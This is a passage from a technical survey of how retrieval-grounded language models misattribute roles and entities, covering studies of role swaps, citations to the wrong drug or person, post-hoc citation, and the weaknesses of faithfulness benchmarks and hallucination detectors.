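Swaps could well be harder for models than substitutions. After a substitution, the remembered name is missing from the passage, so a model can only give it from memory. After a swap, both names are in the passage, and the model can give the remembered answer by picking the wrong one. Swaps are also harder to score automatically. Li and colleagues detect a correction by checking that the original name is present and the altered one absent, but a summary of a lawsuit would normally contain both parties' names, whether or not it reversed their roles.

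Researchers could test role swaps with existing methods. They could take reports of real lawsuits, takeovers and loans between well-known companies, exchange the two names throughout, and ask a model questions such as "Who sued whom?" The memorisation ratio would work unchanged, with the real plaintiff as the original answer and the real defendant as the substitute. A second version with invented names would show how many errors come from misreading alone. None of the conflict studies described here has run this test, so their rates for substituted names can't be read as rates for role swaps.

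### Should a model always follow the document?

Researchers disagree about whether the model in such a test should follow the altered report. *When to Trust Context* (2025) counts it as an error when a model follows a misleading passage. In one example, a passage gives the wrong year for an Iranian village's census, and the model is supposed to give the right year anyway. A test of faithfulness to the passage would count that answer as an error.

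*Task Matters* (2025) argues in effect that both can be right, because the task determines which source the model should use. A user who asks what a report says needs the report's version, while the model's own knowledge may be more useful if the question is what happened. Models have difficulty ignoring a text even when they should. Jeripity Venkata cites the study as finding that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible contradicting passage was present.

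There are strong reasons for a model to follow the documents when people use grounding to check claims. A lawyer who asks what a complaint alleges needs the allegation as written, including any mistakes, which may decide the case. Documents are also often newer than the model, so a model that relies on what it learned in training can get recent events wrong. And if the model corrects a document without saying so, the reader is left with a claim that the cited page doesn't support.

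However, a model that always follows the supplied documents will also repeat their errors. If a forged or careless report names the accuser as the accused, a well-grounded system will repeat the accusation and cite the report. In the medical tests, Mo and colleagues found no point at which the tested models reliably stopped relying on the documents, though they don't argue that models should treat documents in general as unreliable.

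Much of the disagreement disappears if the system keeps the two sources separate. It can report what the document says, then add a warning that the claim conflicts with what the model has learned. The reader can then decide which to believe. But the system can give this warning only where the model has relevant knowledge. The model has none about a law firm's private files, so it can't distinguish a document that reverses the parties from one that gets them right.

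## When a real source is cited for the wrong person or thing

The fourth premise of grounding is that the cited passage is about the party named in the claim. This premise can fail even when the citation is real and the model has copied every detail correctly.

### Three questions about a citation

A source's existence is the easiest thing to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as citations. Depending on the system, 3–13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, though the tool couldn't classify another 10–20%. A system that answers from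 a fixed set of documents can rule out invented sources, as Anthropic's citation feature does.

A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. A model judge rated how well each citing sentence reflected the cited page on a five-point scale, and 30.6% scored 1 or 2, which counts as a failure to reflect the source. Each citation received only one score, so the results don't show how many of these sentences were about the wrong person or thing.

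Whether the source is about the party named sounds like part of the same question, and it would be if every sentence named its subject. Suppose a user asks what Meyer, another investor in Brent, has done about the missing funds. The search finds only the report about Harlow, and the system answers under the heading "Meyer":

> Sued Brent after the company's auditor told the regulator about missing funds.

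The citation leads to the Harlow sentence. That source exists and supports every word of the answer, but it isn't about Meyer. In logical notation, the words of the answer say only that somebody sued Brent:

∃*x* sued(*x*, Brent)

If the report says that Harlow sued Brent, an answer that leaves out who sued Brent still follows from it. But a reader who asked about Meyer will take the answer to mean that Meyer sued Brent, which doesn't follow. Replacing the subject with "she" or "the investor" has the same effect, because "She sued Brent" and "The investor sued Brent" both fit the report and the reader will supply Meyer's name from the question. Tables and bullet points under a person's name work the same way.

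Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish the "statement" that carries a citation from the "underlying claim". They studied Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, and found that its cited statements had a median length of four tokens, often little more than a name. A checker that receives only those words can't identify the claim they belong to.

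### Evidence about the wrong drug

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied this error in medicine. A user asks about drug X, and the system cites a real source of clinical evidence about drug Y as if it were about X. The researchers call this wrong-entity error "deceptive grounding", though their definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

Their benchmark varies several conditions and tests them in combination. Under the most adversarial conditions, the error rates of 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%. Models with extra training on medical or biomedical text reached 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialisation makes the error more common.

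Learned associations between drug names may contribute to these errors. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gave models invented drug names and examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real. It traced some of the information in 55 of them to real drugs, often ones with names similar to the invented one. A model that treats similar names as similar drugs might also accept one drug's trial as evidence about another, and medical training could strengthen this tendency.

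Caruzzo and colleagues then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared, and every remaining failure was a fabrication. The model seems to answer whether or not it has evidence about the right drug. It uses another drug's results if the context contains them and invents results if not. Filtering out passages about other drugs therefore wouldn't be enough to make the answers right, but it might make the errors easier to catch, since no passage would contain the invented result. In the Harlow example, a system without the Harlow report might have made up a lawsuit for Meyer. With or without that report, the right reply is that the documents don't mention any action by Meyer.

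The rates of up to 87% come from conditions chosen to cause errors. The researchers also measured a deployed RAG system on 740 drug-disease pairs, which is a better guide to ordinary use. The rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs probably have fewer documents of their own, so a search is more likely to fill the shortlist with passages about older, similar ones. This is one system in one field, but about one in 13 is a high rate for an error that a doctor has little reason to suspect, because the trial is real and its results may be quoted correctly.

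The researchers also tested an entity-attribution check, which assesses whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Its precision (the share of flagged answers that contained the error) was 97.0%, and its recall (the share of errors it flagged) was 98.7%. They calculated both against human judgements, weighted because some answers were more likely to be selected for review. If these figures held for 1,000 answers with 78 misattributions, the check would flag about 79 answers, 77 of them correctly, and miss one error. In a system that made the error less often, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

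True evidence can also mislead outside medicine. According to a summary of their paper *Lazy Grounding*, Yulin Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a search agent to give wrong answers by planting documents that were all true but answered a slightly different question from the one asked.

### Would a strict entailment test catch it?

A strict test of support should catch this error once the claim names its subject. A report that drug Y reduced relapses by 40% doesn't entail that drug X did. Caruzzo and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the error as invisible to faithfulness, hallucination and citation checks because every claim comes from a real document. The attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues already requires assessors to fill in the subject before they judge a claim. In the Meyer example, a checker that did this would compare "Meyer sued Brent" with a sentence about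 Harlow and find no support.

An automatic check can miss the error if it receives the sentence without the heading or question that supplies the subject. It can also miss the error if it compares the claim with all the retrieved text at once. If one passage names drug X and another contains the 40% figure, an entailment model could accept the combined claim even though no passage connects the two.

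Restoring the claim's subject isn't always enough either, because splitting the document into passages may have removed the subject from the cited one. Suppose the passage reads "The drug reduced relapses by 40%." A strict entailment model should label the claim about X neutral and reject it, but it should also reject a correct claim about Y, because the passage names neither drug. To tell the two claims apart, the checker also needs the drug's name from the document's title or an earlier passage.

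An entailment model can overlook a contradiction even when it has the right texts. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used entity substitution to change a value in the retrieved passages, usually a year, that also appeared in an answer. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original value in 35 cases and cited a passage each time, but none of the cited passages still contained that value. When the model followed the altered text, 96.5% of its citations led to a passage containing the new value.

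An entailment model scored 0.532 at separating these two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, although the task should have been easy. On average, it gave a higher probability of entailment to answers that the passage contradicted (0.329) than to answers that followed the passage (0.214). When the test used the best-matching passage instead of the cited one, three other entailment models also did no better than chance.

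Abbas and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That may often happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this experiment, because they had removed the agreeing value from every passage. The entailment model failed to detect the contradiction between the answer and the passage it was given. It may have had trouble with the material in general, since even answers that followed the text got low scores. A single wrong year or name is a small difference in a long passage. However, the experiment changed numbers, so it doesn't show how often such a model would accept drug X in place of drug Y.

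Restoring the subject therefore makes the error detectable in principle, but how well this works depends on the entailment model. Checking separately whether the claim and the evidence concern the same entity avoids relying on an overall score for that comparison. Caruzzo and colleagues write that no existing framework includes such a check. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents at least a related method, which uses retrieved evidence to detect hallucinations about entities. However, finding the right name in the evidence is a weaker test than establishing that the evidence is about the person or thing with that name.

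### Citing a passage and relying on it

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and "faithful" only if the document also influenced the claim causally. Because the faithfulness of an answer is a different property, "relied on" is a clearer term here. In their example, a model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany writes this and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model didn't rely on the document. They call this post-rationalisation, and it is hard to detect because the answer looks the same either way.

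Support and reliance can come apart in both directions:

| | The model relied on the passage | The model did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the claim** | The model takes from the report that Harlow sued Brent. | The model learned of Harlow's lawsuit in training and cites the report because it agrees. |
| **The passage does not support the claim** | The model takes Harlow's lawsuit for Meyer's. | The model gives a remembered lawsuit by Meyer and cites the Harlow report because it mentions Brent. |

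The misattributions in the drug benchmark seem to belong in the lower left cell, because they disappeared when the researchers removed the evidence. Showing that a model used the document it cites therefore doesn't protect against wrong-entity errors. Whether the model used the document hardly matters to a reader who checks every citation, since a passage that supports the claim is equally good evidence either way. It matters more to someone who can't check everything and takes the citation as a sign that the answer came from the document.

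Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+ for post-rationalisation by taking short cited statements from its answers and appending each one to another document. For example, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, so they added "Carl Weathers" to the text of Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. They then asked the question again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if the document was random, 57% (273 of 476) if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% (290 of 525) if the model had cited it for something else.

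The 57% is the share of planted statements that received a citation, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The figure doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have found the actor's name in a proper source and added the altered document as an extra citation. An article about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" may also look like genuine support. The result for random documents shows more clearly that a name alone is sometimes enough for the model to cite a document, even a speech that has nothing to do with the claim.

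Abbas and colleagues measured answers from memory more directly. The smallest of their six models, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept the original value in 1.2% of testable answers, compared with 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models included a citation in 89–100% of these answers, about as often as in answers that followed the text, so a citation was almost no help in telling whether an answer came from the text or from memory.

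These rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the false year was 2–5 years from the true one and 17.6% when it was 120–200 years away. At first, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still find the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this mistake, which could affect any study using entity substitution, roughly halved the rates.

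Another approach is to have the model list the sources it relied on and then test whether they influenced the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two errors in such lists. An omission is a source that influenced the answer but isn't listed, and a false attribution is a listed source that had no influence. A model could avoid both errors and still say that Harlow's lawsuit was Meyer's, because the Harlow report would have influenced the answer and the model would have listed it.

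### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that determine whether it adds a citation. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. After the answer, the model could start a citation with an opening square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers patched parts of its internal state from one run into the other and measured the effect as

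score = (*d*ₚ − *d*ᵢ) / (*d*ᵣ − *d*ᵢ)

where *d* is how strongly the model prefers the bracket to the full stop. The subscripts stand for the patched run (p), the run with the irrelevant document (i) and the run with the relevant one (r). A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

The word "Uganda" in the question was especially important. Although the question was the same in both runs, replacing the model's internal state at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model matches the name in the question with the same name in the document and carries the result forward. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those that affected the citation most. They suggest that the decision to cite may be made while the answer is being written, rather than follow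 from it.

If other models cite in this way, requiring a cited passage to name the party in question would help prevent citations to passages that never mention that party. It would not prevent role swaps, confusion between two people called Harlow, or the misuse of a clinical report that names drug X only as the comparison for drug Y.

However, the experiment may exaggerate the importance of names. The irrelevant sentences reported the same type of relation about something else, so the model could tell the two kinds of document apart by the names alone. A document about Uganda's largest lake would have been a better test of whether the model also uses what the document says about the country. The study also covers only one fairly small model. On questions that required more than one source, the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time, and 2.4% after the researchers amplified the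 parts they had identified.

### The right tool on the wrong target

An AI agent can make a wrong-entity error by acting on the wrong thing, with no chance for a reader to check a source first. In the office tasks of *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, a failure of this kind has a simple definition:

*t* = *t*\* and *e* ≠ *e*\*

Each task had a right tool and a right target for the agent to choose. Five models attempted 60 tasks with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. With the four methods that required the agent to act, it chose the wrong target in 24.0–26.0% of runs. The rate was 26.0% whether or not the agent had a list of candidate targets.

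The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. When the right calendar event depended on its date or on which event was most recent, agents using the four methods chose the wrong one in 90–100% of runs. The error rate was 20% when several people shared a name and zero for similar customer accounts. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 60 tasks produced about five-sixths of the simplest method's errors. Five of those 13 had no right target, so any action counted as an error, and the method didn't let the agent ask. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary office work. The calendar tasks are more worrying because they had a right answer and the models almost always missed it.

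The other two methods let the agent hold back. Under the simpler one, the agent acted only if the best candidate matched well enough and was clearly better than the second best. Wrong-target actions fell to zero, but the agent completed only 31.7% of tasks, compared with 74.0% when it had to act. Under the stricter one, the agent also had to record evidence for its choice, and it completed 26.0%. With both methods, the agent never asked for clarification when only one target was plausible, but it held back on many tasks that the simplest method got right. That may be acceptable before deleting a customer's record, but an agent that held back as often before opening a document would be of little use.

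## What faithfulness benchmarks measure and what they miss

A company choosing a model for a grounded system will probably start with published faithfulness scores. A model that often reverses the parties to a lawsuit, or cites evidence about the wrong drug, should score badly, but it will do so only if the benchmark counts these as errors and its judges or annotators reliably notice them.

### Scoring whole answers

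Google's FACTS Grounding is one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes prompts that each combine a user's request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model must write a long answer based only on that document. People wrote the prompts, which cover summarizing documents, rewriting them and answering questions in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The benchmark had 1,719 examples when Google DeepMind (2024) launched it in December 2024.

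Some of the prompts directly test whether a model can identify who did what. One supplies a text about how American appeals courts differ on federal marijuana prosecutions and asks what the First Circuit concluded. A model that gave another court's conclusion would make a wrong-entity error and should get no credit, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

In the second version, which keeps the prompts but replaces the judges, a model's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over two model judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these scores for December 2025:

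| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The margins of error are two to three points, so the second, third and fourth places are effectively tied. All of these models now have successors. In Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement, Gemini 3 Pro led with a headline score of 68.8%, but that score averages this benchmark with three others, which test images, memory and web search.

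A year earlier, the top grounding score was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models hadn't become less faithful in the meantime. Google had tested the old and new judges on 320 answers that people had also rated, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply the counts below.

| Judge | Benchmark version | Ungrounded answers accepted (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) |
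|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 58 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | First | 48 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 49 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 22 | 69 |

On average, the three old judges would have passed 86% of these answers and the two new judges 70%. People passed 79%. The change of judges could therefore account for the whole drop in the top score.

The new judges are much better at catching ungrounded answers, but one still accepted about half of them and the other about a third. They also rejected many sound answers. If they did so at the same rate for every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. The rate probably varies between models, so 78% isn't a firm ceiling, but it suggests that a good part of the gap between 74% and 100% may come from the judges' errors.

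Nobody has published what was wrong with the 68 ungrounded answers, so we can't tell how many contained role errors or whether the judges caught them. If five of the answers reversed the parties to an event and both judges accepted all five, the table would look the same.

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs another widely cited leaderboard. Models summarise supplied documents, and a model trained to detect inconsistencies compares each summary with its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that this checker flags as inconsistent. This leaderboard too scores each summary as a whole, so one that swaps the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit counts the same as one that gets a date wrong, if the checker detects the swap at all.

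### How an average can hide role errors

Even with perfect judges, a single error rate for all claims can hide a high error rate for one kind of claim. Suppose annotators check 100 sentences from a system's answers and find 2 errors, a rate of 2%. If both errors are among the 10 sentences that say who did what to whom, the error rate for those sentences is 20%.

| Sentences | Number | Errors | Error rate |
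|---|---|---|---|
| Say who did what to whom | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Everything else | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The developer can truthfully advertise 98% faithfulness, while a lawyer who asks only who sued whom gets a wrong answer one time in five. In general, the overall error rate is

*E* = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*) · *o*

where *w* is the share of sentences that assign roles, *r* is the error rate among those sentences and *o* is the rate among the rest. Someone who knows only *E* can't work out *r*. They can put a limit on it, because *o* can't be negative:

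*r* ≤ *E* / *w*

With *E* at 2% and *w* at 10%, the limit is 20%, as in the example. If half of all sentences assigned roles, the limit would be 4%. A very low overall rate is therefore reassuring if role claims are common in the answers, but benchmark results don't usually include *w*.

A system's overall score can also improve while the system gets worse at reporting who did what. As an invented example, suppose two versions of a system are each tested on 100 sentences, 10 of which say who did what. The old version makes 5 errors, 1 of them about roles. The new version makes 3 errors, all about roles. The overall score rises from 95% to 97%, but the error rate on who did what rises from 10% to 30%. A developer who chose between the versions by overall score would pick the worse one for this purpose.

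Scoring whole answers instead of individual claims gives each role error more weight, since one is enough to fail an answer, but it gives every other unsupported claim the same weight. A score of 70% therefore doesn't show whether the other 30% of answers failed because of reversed roles, invented details or both.

### Marking the unsupported words

In some benchmarks, people mark the exact words that the source doesn't support. RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) covers question answering, summaries and texts written from structured records, such as the data on a restaurant. Its test set has 2,700 responses. FaithBench (Bao et al., 2025) has 750 summaries, written by ten models that each summarised the same 75 passages.

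RAGTruth and FaithBench also label the errors, using schemes that *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, October 2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, describes. In RAGTruth, annotators decide whether the marked words conflict with the source or have no basis in it, and whether the error is evident or subtle. In FaithBench, they classify each error as questionable, benign or unwanted, and divide the unwanted ones into contradictions and unsupported additions.

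None of these labels separates role errors from other errors. In RAGTruth, "Brent sued Harlow" could be labeled as either conflict or baseless information, depending on how strictly the annotator reads it. Anyone counting role errors would have to search both categories, which also include wrong dates and invented quotations.

Belikova and Rykov note that benchmarks with only two labels, hallucinated or not, give the same label to a contradiction, an invented addition and a substituted name. A detector can then score well by finding whichever of these errors is most common.

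Marking words works well for a wrong year, where one word is clearly at fault. In a role swap, every word occurs in the source and the error lies in the arrangement. One annotator might mark the whole of "Brent sued Harlow", another the two names, and a third only "Brent". Suppose the annotator has marked all three words and a detector marks only "Brent". Its precision is 1, because the word it marked is in the annotated span, and its recall is 1/3. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score:

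F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.5. A stricter version that requires identical boundaries gives 0. Span Coverage F1, proposed by Belikova and Rykov, accepts any marking inside the annotated span and gives 1. All three scores are for the same detected error. If the annotator had marked "Brent" and the detector all three words, the first two scores would stay the same, but the third would fall from 1 to 0.

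To test how much this matters, Belikova and Rykov used 154 answers that several people had marked. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the others' marks. When they counted as wrong only the words that a majority of the others had marked, the score for identical boundaries was 0.288 and the coverage score was 0.410. When they counted every word that any of the others had marked, the boundary score fell to 0.071 and the coverage score rose to 0.750. They also show a clear weakness in the new score, which is that a detector can get a perfect result by marking a single character inside each annotated span.

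They conclude that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks are alike in many other ways. They compare benchmarks by unit (a whole answer, a claim or a span of words), by the types of error that the labels distinguish, and by where the errors come from. Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made in normal use, some provoke mistakes, for example by withholding a document, and others insert them on purpose.

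The number of role swaps in a benchmark depends on where its errors come from. A benchmark of natural mistakes may contain too few to measure anything, because it includes only those the tested models happened to make. If the builders insert the mistakes themselves, the benchmark includes only the role swaps they thought of.

### Scores by type of error

The obvious remedy for a misleading average is a separate score for each type of error. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Halluverse-M3* for three types of error in four languages. They took correct answers to questions and correct summaries of conversations, and had a language model insert one error into each. Two native speakers then checked every result.

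Their definitions use nearly the same notation as sued(Harlow, Brent). In an entity-level error, the predicate stays the same but at least one participant changes, as when "Harlow sued Brent" becomes "Okoye sued Brent". In a relation-level error, the participants stay the same but the predicate or a detail such as a date changes, as when "Harlow sued Brent" becomes "Harlow settled with Brent". A sentence-level error is a statement that corresponds to nothing in the original, such as an added sentence about the resignation of Brent's treasurer.

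Fourteen models had to name the type of each error. The table gives the English results for four of them, including the best and worst. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Model | Entity: answers | Entity: summaries | Relation: answers | Relation: summaries | Sentence: answers | Sentence: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 90.1% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 67.6% |
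| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 88.6% | 85.1% | 77.3% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 86.9% | 83.5% | 75.1% | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 58.4% | 52.9% | 45.1% |

Every model did best on entity errors and worst on sentence errors, and the gap is too large for one average to be sufficient. GPT-4o averaged about 80% on English summaries, which is close to its result for relation errors but about 10 points below its result for entity errors and 12 points above its result for sentence errors.

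Under the formula, a role swap is an entity error, because sued(Brent, Harlow) has the same predicate as the original but a different participant in each position. Even so, we can infer little about swaps from the 96.1% score in the first column, for several reasons.

The most important difference from checking a grounded answer is that the models saw the original text beside the edited one and knew that the edited one contained an error. They only had to compare two short texts and name the kind of change. Someone checking a grounded answer has no correct version to compare it with. They have a long document that may describe the relevant event in different words, and they don't know whether anything is wrong. The answers to questions came with a reference answer but no supplied document. The summaries were based on conversations, but the task was still to compare one summary with another.

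The entity edits probably include few swaps, because the instruction was to substitute another plausible name, which would normally produce "Okoye sued Brent" and not "Brent sued Harlow". The entity and relation types also overlap for claims about who said something. If an edit changes the person who told the regulator about the missing funds from Okoye to Harlow, it is an entity error under the formula, because one participant has changed, but the editing instructions list changes of attribution under relation errors. A reader looking for the success rate for wrong speakers therefore wouldn't know which column to use.

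GPT-4o also had an advantage because it had made the edits. The advantage can't have been very large, since GPT-4.1 scored within two points of GPT-4o everywhere, although a model from the same company might share some of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was within five points. Current models are well ahead of all of these and would presumably score higher. The order of difficulty was the same for all fourteen models, which makes it a more reliable result than any individual percentage. But it only shows how hard the errors are to classify, and an invented sentence could be hard to classify and still easy to notice.

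### Detectors on unfamiliar material

A detector that scores very well on one benchmark can fail on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) combines six datasets, including RAGTruth and FaithBench, in which people marked unsupported words. It contains 6,461 texts from six kinds of task. The table shows word-level F1 scores for four detectors on four parts of it.

| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Older summaries |
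|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth's own detector | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

The first two detectors were trained on examples from RAGTruth. They do very well on new texts from that collection but much worse on FaithBench, even though their training included summarising. GPT-5 mini had only written instructions and no special training. Its scores never reach the specialists' highest, but they vary less, and it did best of the four on FaithBench.

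Part of the explanation is that a trained detector learns the error rate of its training data. Annotators marked an average of 3.0% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries as errors and 15.4% in FaithBench's, so a detector trained on RAGTruth marks too little in FaithBench. In PsiloQA, 96% of the training examples contained a hallucination, so a detector trained on it flags too much in texts that are mostly correct.

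This makes it risky to infer how well a detector handles roles from its score on other material. A law firm's files differ from RAGTruth's material in subject and style, and probably in how often answers about them go wrong. Role swaps might also be much more common in the firm's answers than in the training examples, in which case a detector could have had little chance to learn to recognize them.

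Huang and Lane also examined what GPT-5 mini missed. People had marked 10,066 spans, and the detector flagged at least part of 7,542 of them. GPT-5.4 then sorted the remaining 2,524 by cause:

| Cause | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

A labelling error is a case where the detector was arguably right not to flag the words, because the source supported them or the annotator had marked a stray fragment. If the 64% figure is correct, much of the apparent failure in such benchmarks comes from errors in the human labels, and small differences between detectors mean little.

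Misattribution covers facts about one entity that the text applies to another, and claims assigned to the wrong source. Most role errors would fit there. Its share is 7%, which rises to about a fifth, or roughly 180 spans, once the labelling errors are removed. Nobody knows how many misattributions the detector found, so 180 could be a small or a large part of the total.

Two features of the analysis could make role errors look rarer than they are. First, GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the detector it was assessing. If both models misread a passage in the same way, a role swap that the annotator had correctly marked would be counted as a labelling error. Huang and Lane advise treating GPT-5.4's sorting as approximate, since no experts checked it. Second, any overlap counted as a success, so a detector that flagged a date inside a marked sentence was credited with finding the error,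 even if the annotator had marked the sentence because it reversed the parties.

### A benchmark that word counts can nearly solve

High scores can also come from features of the test unrelated to faithfulness. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six collections of correct and hallucinated answers that researchers use to test detectors. For HaluEval, one of the most popular, they built a deliberately simple baseline that doesn't use a language model. It turns each text into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measures the cosine similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer.

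The baseline scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody could deploy it, because real detectors don't normally get a reference answer. But in HaluEval and three of the other collections, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu set them up, the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so a detector that reads a model's internal state could pick up the same differences in wording. One such detector, which they designed themselves, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this form and only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

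The result has an implication for role swaps that can be worked out from the score. A role swap leaves the word counts unchanged, so a method that only counts words can't detect it. The score of 0.98 is the probability that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that differ from the correct ones only in word order. For these the method can do no better than a coin toss, so

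0.98 ≤ (1 − *f*) · 1 + *f* · ½

and *f* can be at most 0.04. Of the 250 wrong answers in their sample, then, no more than about 10 could have been pure role swaps. A detector that failed on every one of them could still get an excellent score on HaluEval.

If a word-counting method does well on a benchmark, the benchmark's errors mostly change which words appear, so it is a poor test for errors that only rearrange them.

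Hussain and Kantarcioglu recommend collections such as RAGTruth, in which models wrote the answers freely and people judged them afterwards. The detectors they tested did badly on RAGTruth. They write that all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their detailed results also include a 0.39 and a 0.78. Huang and Lane report high F1 scores on RAGTruth, which is consistent with these results because they tested a different kind of detector. Most of the detectors in *PARALLAX* look for signs of error in a model's internal state or its word probabilities. Those in *SHAM-Bench* read the answer alongside the source, as anyone checking a claim about who did what would have to do.

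### What a benchmark for role errors would need

To test checkers, researchers could write four claims for each source sentence. For the Harlow sentence, the claims would be these:

| Claim | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Harlow sued Brent. | Supported |
| Brent was sued by Harlow. | Supported |
| Brent sued Harlow. | Not supported |
| Harlow was sued by Brent. | Not supported |

Each supported claim has an unsupported partner with the same words, so counting words can't distinguish them. A checker that rejects any claim whose names are in a different order from the source would wrongly reject the second claim and wrongly accept the fourth. The fairest score would count a source only if the checker got all four claims right, which would happen one time in sixteen by guessing. Wu and Zhang's test of search systems works similarly.

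The sources would also have to vary. In half of them, the less expected party should act, since otherwise a checker could succeed by relying on who usually sues whom. Some should report two lawsuits between the same parties, and some should give the name only in an earlier sentence. Errors involving the wrong entity or the wrong speaker need their own test sets and separate scores, because a checker that detects an unfamiliar name may still miss a reversal. Given the results from *SHAM-Bench*, it would also be sensible to keep whole subject areas out of any training data.

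Researchers can use invented errors to measure how well a checker works, but not how often models make such mistakes. To measure that, annotators have to check every claim about who did what in real answers from current models. They should report the error rate per claim of this kind, not per sentence or per answer, so that a large number of easy sentences can't lower it.

Annotators would need to check a manageable number of claims. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no error in *n* independent claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that a model gets fewer than 1% of role claims wrong, annotators would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. If one sentence in ten assigns a role, they would have to read about 3,000 sentences. To compare two models with error rates near 1%, they would need several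 times as many.

If model judges rather than people count role errors, the judges' miss rate for those errors has to be published next to the result. Suppose a judge finds 1 role error in 100 claims. If it catches nine in ten such errors, the true rate is slightly above 1%, but if it catches one in five, the true rate is about 5%. The tests of the FACTS judges would have provided this miss rate if the people who rated the 320 answers had also recorded the type of each error.

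Researchers could start with RAGTruth, where annotators have already marked the unsupported words, and sort the marked passages by whether they swap the participants' roles. This would take far less work than building a new benchmark and would give a first count of naturally occurring role errors, though only for models from 2024 or earlier.

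## What audits of deployed systems have found

Audits test deployed products with their own document collections and search, whereas benchmarks test models on material prepared by researchers. A failure at any stage of the product can therefore affect an audit's result. Auditors have graded thousands of answers from legal, medical and news tools, and some have described in detail errors about who did what. None of the audits described here published a separate count of these errors, so nobody can calculate their rate from the results.

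### Litigants, judges and courts

A court ruling usually sets out what each side argued and what the lower courts decided before it gives the court's own decision. Only that decision can bind later courts, so a legal research tool has to keep track of who said what.

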